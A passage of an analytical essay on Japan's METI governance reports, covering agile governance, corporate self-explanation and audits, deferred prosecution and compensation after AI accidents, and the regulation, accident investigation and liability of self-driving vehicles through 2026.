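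In METI's defense, ministries already consult industry when they write detailed rules, often with little public attention, and an open process for writing guidelines might be an improvement. But with a detailed rule, citizens can at least see what the government has decided. When a law states only that a product must be safe, the important decisions are made in the guidelines, and the public has more reason to care who wrote them.

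### Goals that keep changing

The second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), named the model "agile governance" and changed its basic premise. The 2020 report justified goal-based law on the grounds that goals hardly change, but in 2021 METI wrote that goals "will constantly change" along with technology and society. The contradiction arises partly because the second report distinguishes several levels of goals. Happiness and liberty remain the ultimate goals. Below them are core values such as human rights and fair competition, whose interpretation can shift, and then concrete objectives, on which people may differ widely. The 2020 report had also allowed for reviews of whether a rule's goal is still necessary.

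The change still matters because METI had treated goals such as privacy and fair competition as nearly fixed. METI now also recognises that goals can conflict. For example, greater transparency in a system that handles personal data may put privacy at risk.

Agile governance is a cycle with two loops. Those responsible for a system analyse the conditions and risks, set goals, design the system, run it and evaluate the results. They then improve the system if it misses its goals, and reconsider the goals if outside conditions have changed. METI applies this cycle to companies, markets, infrastructure and individuals as well as to regulation, and asks for stakeholder participation, a clear allocation of responsibility and remedies for people who are harmed.

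This is more realistic than a list of permanent goals. It also makes the objection of March 2020 harder to answer, since people who take part in the cycle can now change the aims as well as the methods. Companies lose some certainty, because a system that meets the current goal may fall short when the goal changes.

METI's third report, in 2022, gave more space to participation, with separate sections on the public's part in government policy and on dialogue about how companies govern themselves. To illustrate the need for participation, METI cited Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a data-driven district in Toronto and abandoned it in May 2020 after residents protested about the use of their data. METI believes the protests ended the project, but the company blamed economic uncertainty. The case is therefore weaker evidence than METI suggests, though the company clearly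 had not won the residents' trust.

METI also reported a very positive response from readers around the world. Similar efforts were under way internationally. In 2020 a group of governments formed a network called Agile Nations to cooperate on rules for innovation, and in October 2021 the OECD adopted a recommendation on agile regulation. In Japan, a government committee set up in November 2021 to oversee digital reform made "agile and flexible governance" one of its common principles.

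### From agile governance to AI policy

METI's model has influenced AI policy most clearly through guidelines. By 2022 METI could cite new Japanese guidelines on AI governance and on privacy. In April 2024 METI and the communications ministry replaced several earlier documents with the non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business*, which recommend agile governance by name. Under these guidelines, companies that develop, provide or use AI should assess risks, set goals, build suitable controls and keep revising them.

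Japan's AI law of May 2025, which came fully into force that September, is less closely connected to the 2020 report. It promotes research and use of AI, tells the government to prepare guidelines, and lets officials investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice. Businesses have to cooperate with government measures, but the law contains no fines. The law fits METI's preference for guidance over detailed rules, but it lacks the other half of the report's design, in which a law sets a binding goal and the state can penalise a company that fails to meet it.

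## How companies would answer for their systems

When a law sets only a goal, inspectors have no list of required actions to check. METI therefore wants each company to design its own way of reaching the goal, monitor the results and explain them to outsiders. It calls this "comply and explain", a variation on the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance codes.

Japan's codes for listed companies and institutional investors use the older rule, "comply or explain". A company either follows a principle or explains why it does not, and if it follows the principle, it can simply say so. METI thinks such a statement is not enough when companies can reach the same goal in many ways and people have different ideas of what is safe. Under "comply and explain", a company has to meet the legal goal and also show how it does so, by describing its system design and how it finds and controls risks.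 It then revises the design in response to regulators and the market. METI adds that this may mean reorganising the company, citing the computer scientist Melvin Conway's observation that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication.

### Checking the explanation

METI also wants assurance, meaning a check that the company's explanations are true. The simplest form is a self-check, followed by peer review, internal audit, agreed procedures (an outsider runs specific tests that the parties settled in advance), third-party review and external audit. The choice depends on how much trust the company needs to earn and how much the matter affects society. A self-check is enough if the company's own periodic monitoring satisfies the people concerned, but METI prefers an outside check if the company has to show a regulator that it followed the rules.

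METI would have the law require disclosure or an external audit for some important matters, as it already does for listed companies' accounts. For the rest, METI hopes markets will reward companies that earn trust. It suggests benchmarks that link trust to a company's value and its access to finance, grades for managers, and certificates from officials or neutral experts. It does not want companies to disclose everything, because the cost could hold back innovation. It also warns that making companies hand over source code and data could endanger trade secrets and basic rights.

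METI does not resolve how auditors would judge a company that departs from its guidelines. It cites the Japanese accountants' institute's requirements for an assurance engagement, which include a suitable standard to judge by. Financial auditors have accounting rules for this, and METI expects guidelines to serve as the standard for software, but it also wants companies to feel free to depart from them. If a company uses a new method, an auditor could confirm that it did what it described, but would have no agreed basis for calling the result safe enough.

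### Live data and regular review

METI expects cheap sensors and connected systems to replace many periodic reports with live data. A company could watch its whole supply chain instead of single transactions, and use the data to forecast problems. METI uses the term RegTech for technology that helps companies comply and SupTech for technology that helps regulators supervise. For example, a bank could connect its systems to the regulator's, so officials could look up what they need and the bank would file fewer reports. This would give officials more time for the riskiest areas.

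Companies, the government or communities would also regularly report the results of monitoring, and experts in business, technology, law and policy would evaluate them. Companies could then improve their systems, the government could revise the rules, and users could decide whether to keep using the services. METI wants these reviews to give companies credit for what they do well, not mainly to criticize them, and hopes this will build trust.

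The report's working example is the Act on Improvement of Transparency and Fairness in Trading on Specified Digital Platforms, which was due to take effect in 2021. The Act first covered large online shopping malls and app stores. According to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), these companies must disclose their terms to users and warn users before changing them. They must also submit a report assessing their own performance, which METI's minister must evaluate. METI thinks the rest of its model could work for such platforms too.

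The Act suits trading disputes better than AI safety. Merchants who sell through a platform know whether it warned them of new terms, so they can contradict the platform's self-assessment if it is too favorable. People outside a carmaker have no comparable way of knowing how often its software nearly caused a crash.

### Volkswagen and the limits of self-reporting

METI gives two examples of software that regulators struggled to check. The first is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which broke in 2015. The second is the European Commission's 2017 ruling against Google for placing its own shopping-comparison service high in search results and its competitors' services lower.

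Both cases are also evidence against relying on companies' own explanations. Volkswagen had told regulators for years that its cars complied, and a self-check or a friendly peer review would probably have reached the same conclusion. Live data would not have helped much if it came from the same rigged software. American researchers exposed the gap between test results and real emissions by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. They could do this without reading the code, but they needed their own instruments and a setting the company had not prepared for.

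METI's list of assurance methods could include such tests. But METI chooses among the methods by how much trust a company needs, and it should also consider how much the company would gain by cheating. According to METI's minutes, someone at the study group's August 2020 meeting warned that voluntary efforts based on good faith might not secure compliance. The speaker proposed that industry, government, universities and citizens patrol cyber-physical systems together, and advised against leaving the patrols to the police or the army because that could threaten people's freedom.

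### Penalties that fit the harm

METI proposes that a company that breaks the law should face a penalty large enough to make compliance worthwhile. It would base the penalty on the violation's effect on society and degree of risk, rather than apply the same penalty to every violation of a given type. It also counts on publicity, since a government announcement of a violation can hurt a company's sales, share price and ability to raise money. In some sectors, the government could also bar violators from bidding for public contracts.

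METI accepts that publicity works only if customers have enough information and can go elsewhere. A dominant platform may therefore survive bad news that would ruin a small competitor, even if the platform did more harm. Excluding a company from public contracts has a similar weakness when the government depends on that company.

Private bodies would also do some of the enforcing. Platforms already delete posts and suspend accounts, industry bodies withdraw certificates, and auditors issue adverse opinions. METI wants third parties to review these decisions because private enforcers do not always follow fair procedures.

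Three other measures support enforcement. Online dispute resolution would make it cheaper to pursue small claims, which people seldom take to court. A common ID system would help officials identify people and companies online, though METI wants more discussion of when pseudonyms would be enough. METI also wants clearer rules on when Japanese law applies abroad and more cooperation with foreign authorities.

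### After an AI accident

METI's most unusual proposal is to offer companies deferred prosecution agreements, which American prosecutors already use with companies, after accidents that nobody could easily have predicted. The company would report the accident to the authorities. If finding the cause required specialist knowledge, the government could set up a committee to investigate and recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. Prosecutors would hold back charges if the company had taken adequate precautions, cooperated with the inquiry and promised any necessary improvements to its product or development process.

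Members of the study group had discussed the idea since September 2019, when, according to METI's minutes, the proposal was to run an administrative inquiry alongside the agreement and collect what companies disclosed. If the information showed that one model of self-driving car was especially likely to crash, engineers would meet to redesign it. In October, the minutes show, a member suggested dropping liability altogether where a company could prove that it had kept the risk fairly low in advance. Deferred prosecution would then apply to systems that everyone knew were hard to control beforehand, and the company would keep correcting them.

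Existing Japanese law does not provide for deferred prosecution of companies. Prosecutors can bargain with suspects, but METI describes that system as a way to collect evidence, not as an alternative to punishment. They can also suspend an indictment, but have difficulty supervising a company afterwards. More fundamentally, Japanese criminal law does not hold companies liable for accidents caused by their products, so there is no charge against the company to defer. Prosecutors may instead charge individual developers or managers with professional negligence causing death. METI's proposal would therefore require a change to the law on corporate crime, and METI would also want to link prosecution with administrative sanctions.

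Criminal procedure would have to change too. In the Lockheed bribery case, the Supreme Court rejected testimony that American witnesses gave in return for immunity, because Japanese law did not provide for such a bargain. METI infers that prosecutors cannot safely rely on their existing discretion to build a system of negotiated justice.

Inatani, the Kyoto law scholar, gave the fullest defence of the plan at the August 2020 meeting. He warned that the first report's model still had a problem with regulatory capture, and that the state had too little leverage to make companies cooperate sincerely. According to METI's minutes, he proposed amending the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, making companies give up their profits from violations and tying fines to their revenue. Companies could then avoid a serious penalty through deferred prosecution. His argument is convincing on this point, because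 a company has little reason to disclose damaging facts to avoid a small fine.

### Leniency, discretion and victims

One objection is that large companies would be punished too lightly. METI favors deferral partly because prosecution can threaten a company's survival, and prosecutors are likely to take that risk more seriously when thousands of jobs are at stake. Large companies also have more data and lawyers to bring to a negotiation. Fines tied to revenue would offset some of this advantage, but METI's 2020 report does not propose them.

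Prosecutors would also gain broad discretion to judge whether a company had taken adequate precautions, cooperated enough and made sufficient improvements. METI wants them to publish guidelines on how they use this power. It does not propose that a judge approve each agreement, as English law requires, though this would be a stronger safeguard.

Inatani's version relies on companies' honesty in another way. It makes a company responsible for harms whose likelihood it could have calculated, while society shares the harms that nobody could have calculated. When someone at the August meeting asked how to tell the two apart, the answer was that the system would have to start from what companies declared, and that more risks would gradually become calculable with experience. But a company that has just injured someone has a strong incentive to say that the accident was unforeseeable, so an independent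 inquiry would have to test this claim.

Victims and their families may want punishment even when an agreement would make the next accident less likely. METI recognises this and calls for guaranteed compensation and a procedure for dealing with people's feelings about punishment. It does not say what the procedure would be, or whether victims could object to an agreement.

### Compensation when nobody is at fault

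Victims seeking compensation usually have to prove negligence. The Product Liability Act makes compensation easier to get, but METI notes that the Act's scope is limited and that an AI provider may not have enough money to pay. METI therefore wants society to share the risk through insurance or similar arrangements, especially for systems such as self-driving cars that can seriously injure people.

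Ordinary insurance may not be enough, because insurers need some estimate of how often accidents will happen. The solution discussed in August was closer to social security, with the whole population paying a little because everyone benefits from the technology. Victims would first receive a lump sum and could still sue if they were not satisfied. METI's minutes name compensation for medical accidents as a possible model.

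### Self-driving cars from rules to accidents

METI added an appendix that applies its model to self-driving cars. Its example of rule-making is the 2018 safety guidelines, which set qualitative requirements. The transport ministry has since found that it needs more detail. In May 2025 the ministry's working group on automated driving recommended testing cars against specific dangerous situations, in simulations and on test tracks. The cars would have to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a standard that the ministry still had to define more precisely. The group wanted to put this detail into guidelines first, to keep the rules flexible. This fits METI's model, but the people who write the guidelines still have to work out much of what a simple safety goal requires.

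Binding standards had also fallen behind. They were written for vehicles with drivers, so a car without a steering wheel needed an individual exemption from rules on equipment such as mirrors. On 19 November 2026 the ministry published draft standards for vehicles without a driver's seat, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The drafts would create a new category for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the automated system is driving. The public can comment until 19 December.

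For monitoring, METI welcomed two changes that parliament made in 2019. The first applies to Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions but may ask the driver to take over. The driver may use a phone or watch a screen if the car is in good repair, the conditions for automated driving hold and the driver is ready to take over immediately. The second requires manufacturers to get the transport minister's permission before sending software that modifies cars already in use. The transport ministry's summary of the 2019 bill also includes this permit system.

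The permit system is an old-fashioned kind of control, in which an official approves each change in advance, though METI calls it forward-looking because cars will soon receive updates as often as phones do. Prior approval may well be right for brakes and steering, where a bad update could cause thousands of cars to fail in the same way. The system also shows that METI was willing to accept prior approval when the danger was great enough, which is not clear from its general argument against detailed advance rules.

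For enforcement, METI wanted Japan to investigate accidents as the United States does through its National Transportation Safety Board, and to consider using deferred prosecution to encourage companies to hand over data. A committee at ITARDA, a foundation that studies traffic accidents, has since taken on investigations. It has no legal powers and depends on people agreeing to talk. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation and had been unable to question some people involved in an accident, including victims, according to the working group.

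Recent accidents show the need for stronger accountability. The Machine Record's *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial*, an entry in an online registry, describes a crash in Hachioji in August 2025 that slightly injured three passengers. The bus swerved into a tree while trying to return to a target position from 22 seconds earlier. The Tokyo government, which ran the trial, announced this cause itself. When another of its buses hit a kerb in February 2026, the government could not say whether the software or the driver had been in control, according to The Machine Record.

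Investigators with an interest in the result can still be candid. In April 2026 a bus run by Yahiko Village struck and injured two pedestrians after its operator switched to manual driving. The village appointed a committee, which in a draft report that November blamed poor risk assessment and training, unclear responsibilities and a culture that put showing results ahead of safety, according to The Machine Record. But the public should not have to rely on whoever runs a system to appoint candid investigators.

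The working group wanted the Japan Transport Safety Board to take over serious cases. The Board already investigates aircraft, railway and shipping accidents. It is independent, keeps its inquiries separate from decisions about blame, and can require people to submit reports and evidence. Under the plan, it would examine accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, or could have done so, and dangerous violations such as running a red light. Manufacturers would have to report such events, and the ministry would collect information on minor accidents and near misses.

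The plan covers only Level 3 and above, and at Level 3 it covers only accidents in which the automated system was driving or had been until just before the collision. Both Tokyo buses were running at Level 2, in which a human driver remains responsible, so the Board would not investigate similar crashes. This is a serious gap, because the Hachioji crash came from the kind of software defect that other operators would want to know about.

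The Board did not yet have these powers at the start of December 2026. The government planned to change the rules so that the Board could investigate automated vehicles, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the Chinese site ITHome on 1 December. The transport ministry also planned to submit a bill that would make developers of self-driving systems share the duty to recall faulty vehicles, in the parliamentary session opening in January 2027. A carmaker that buys its software from another company may be unable to find or fix a fault quickly. Waymo, Google's sister company, plans to start a driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027.

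If the Board gets its powers, manufacturers will have to hand over the data it requests, whether or not prosecutors offer anything in return. This weakens METI's case for deferred prosecution, though an incentive might still bring out facts investigators did not know to ask about. Employees who fear a negligence charge may also remain reluctant to talk.

### Liability in 2026

Japan has decided more about compensation than about punishment. For cars up to Level 4, the level at which a car needs no driver within set conditions, the working group kept the existing rule that whoever operates a vehicle pays for the injuries it causes. Operators escape liability only if they prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or another third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. A taxi company remains liable even if it hires a technology firm to run its driverless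 cars, and it must ensure that the firm updates the software and maps, but passengers are not liable. Victims can therefore be compensated without finding the fault in the software, and the operator's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Japan does not appear to have adopted deferred prosecution for AI accidents. Transport ministry slides from November 2025 list criminal liability for self-driving accidents as a question the Justice Ministry was examining, and the vehicle reforms planned a year later do not settle it.

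For other AI systems, the government is at an earlier stage. On 24 November 2026 a panel of 12 experts began work on liability and compensation, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Shishido, the vice chair of METI's study group, chairs the panel. One question is whether the user, the service provider or the developer should pay when an AI agent buys something its user did not want or fails to cancel a hotel booking. The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.
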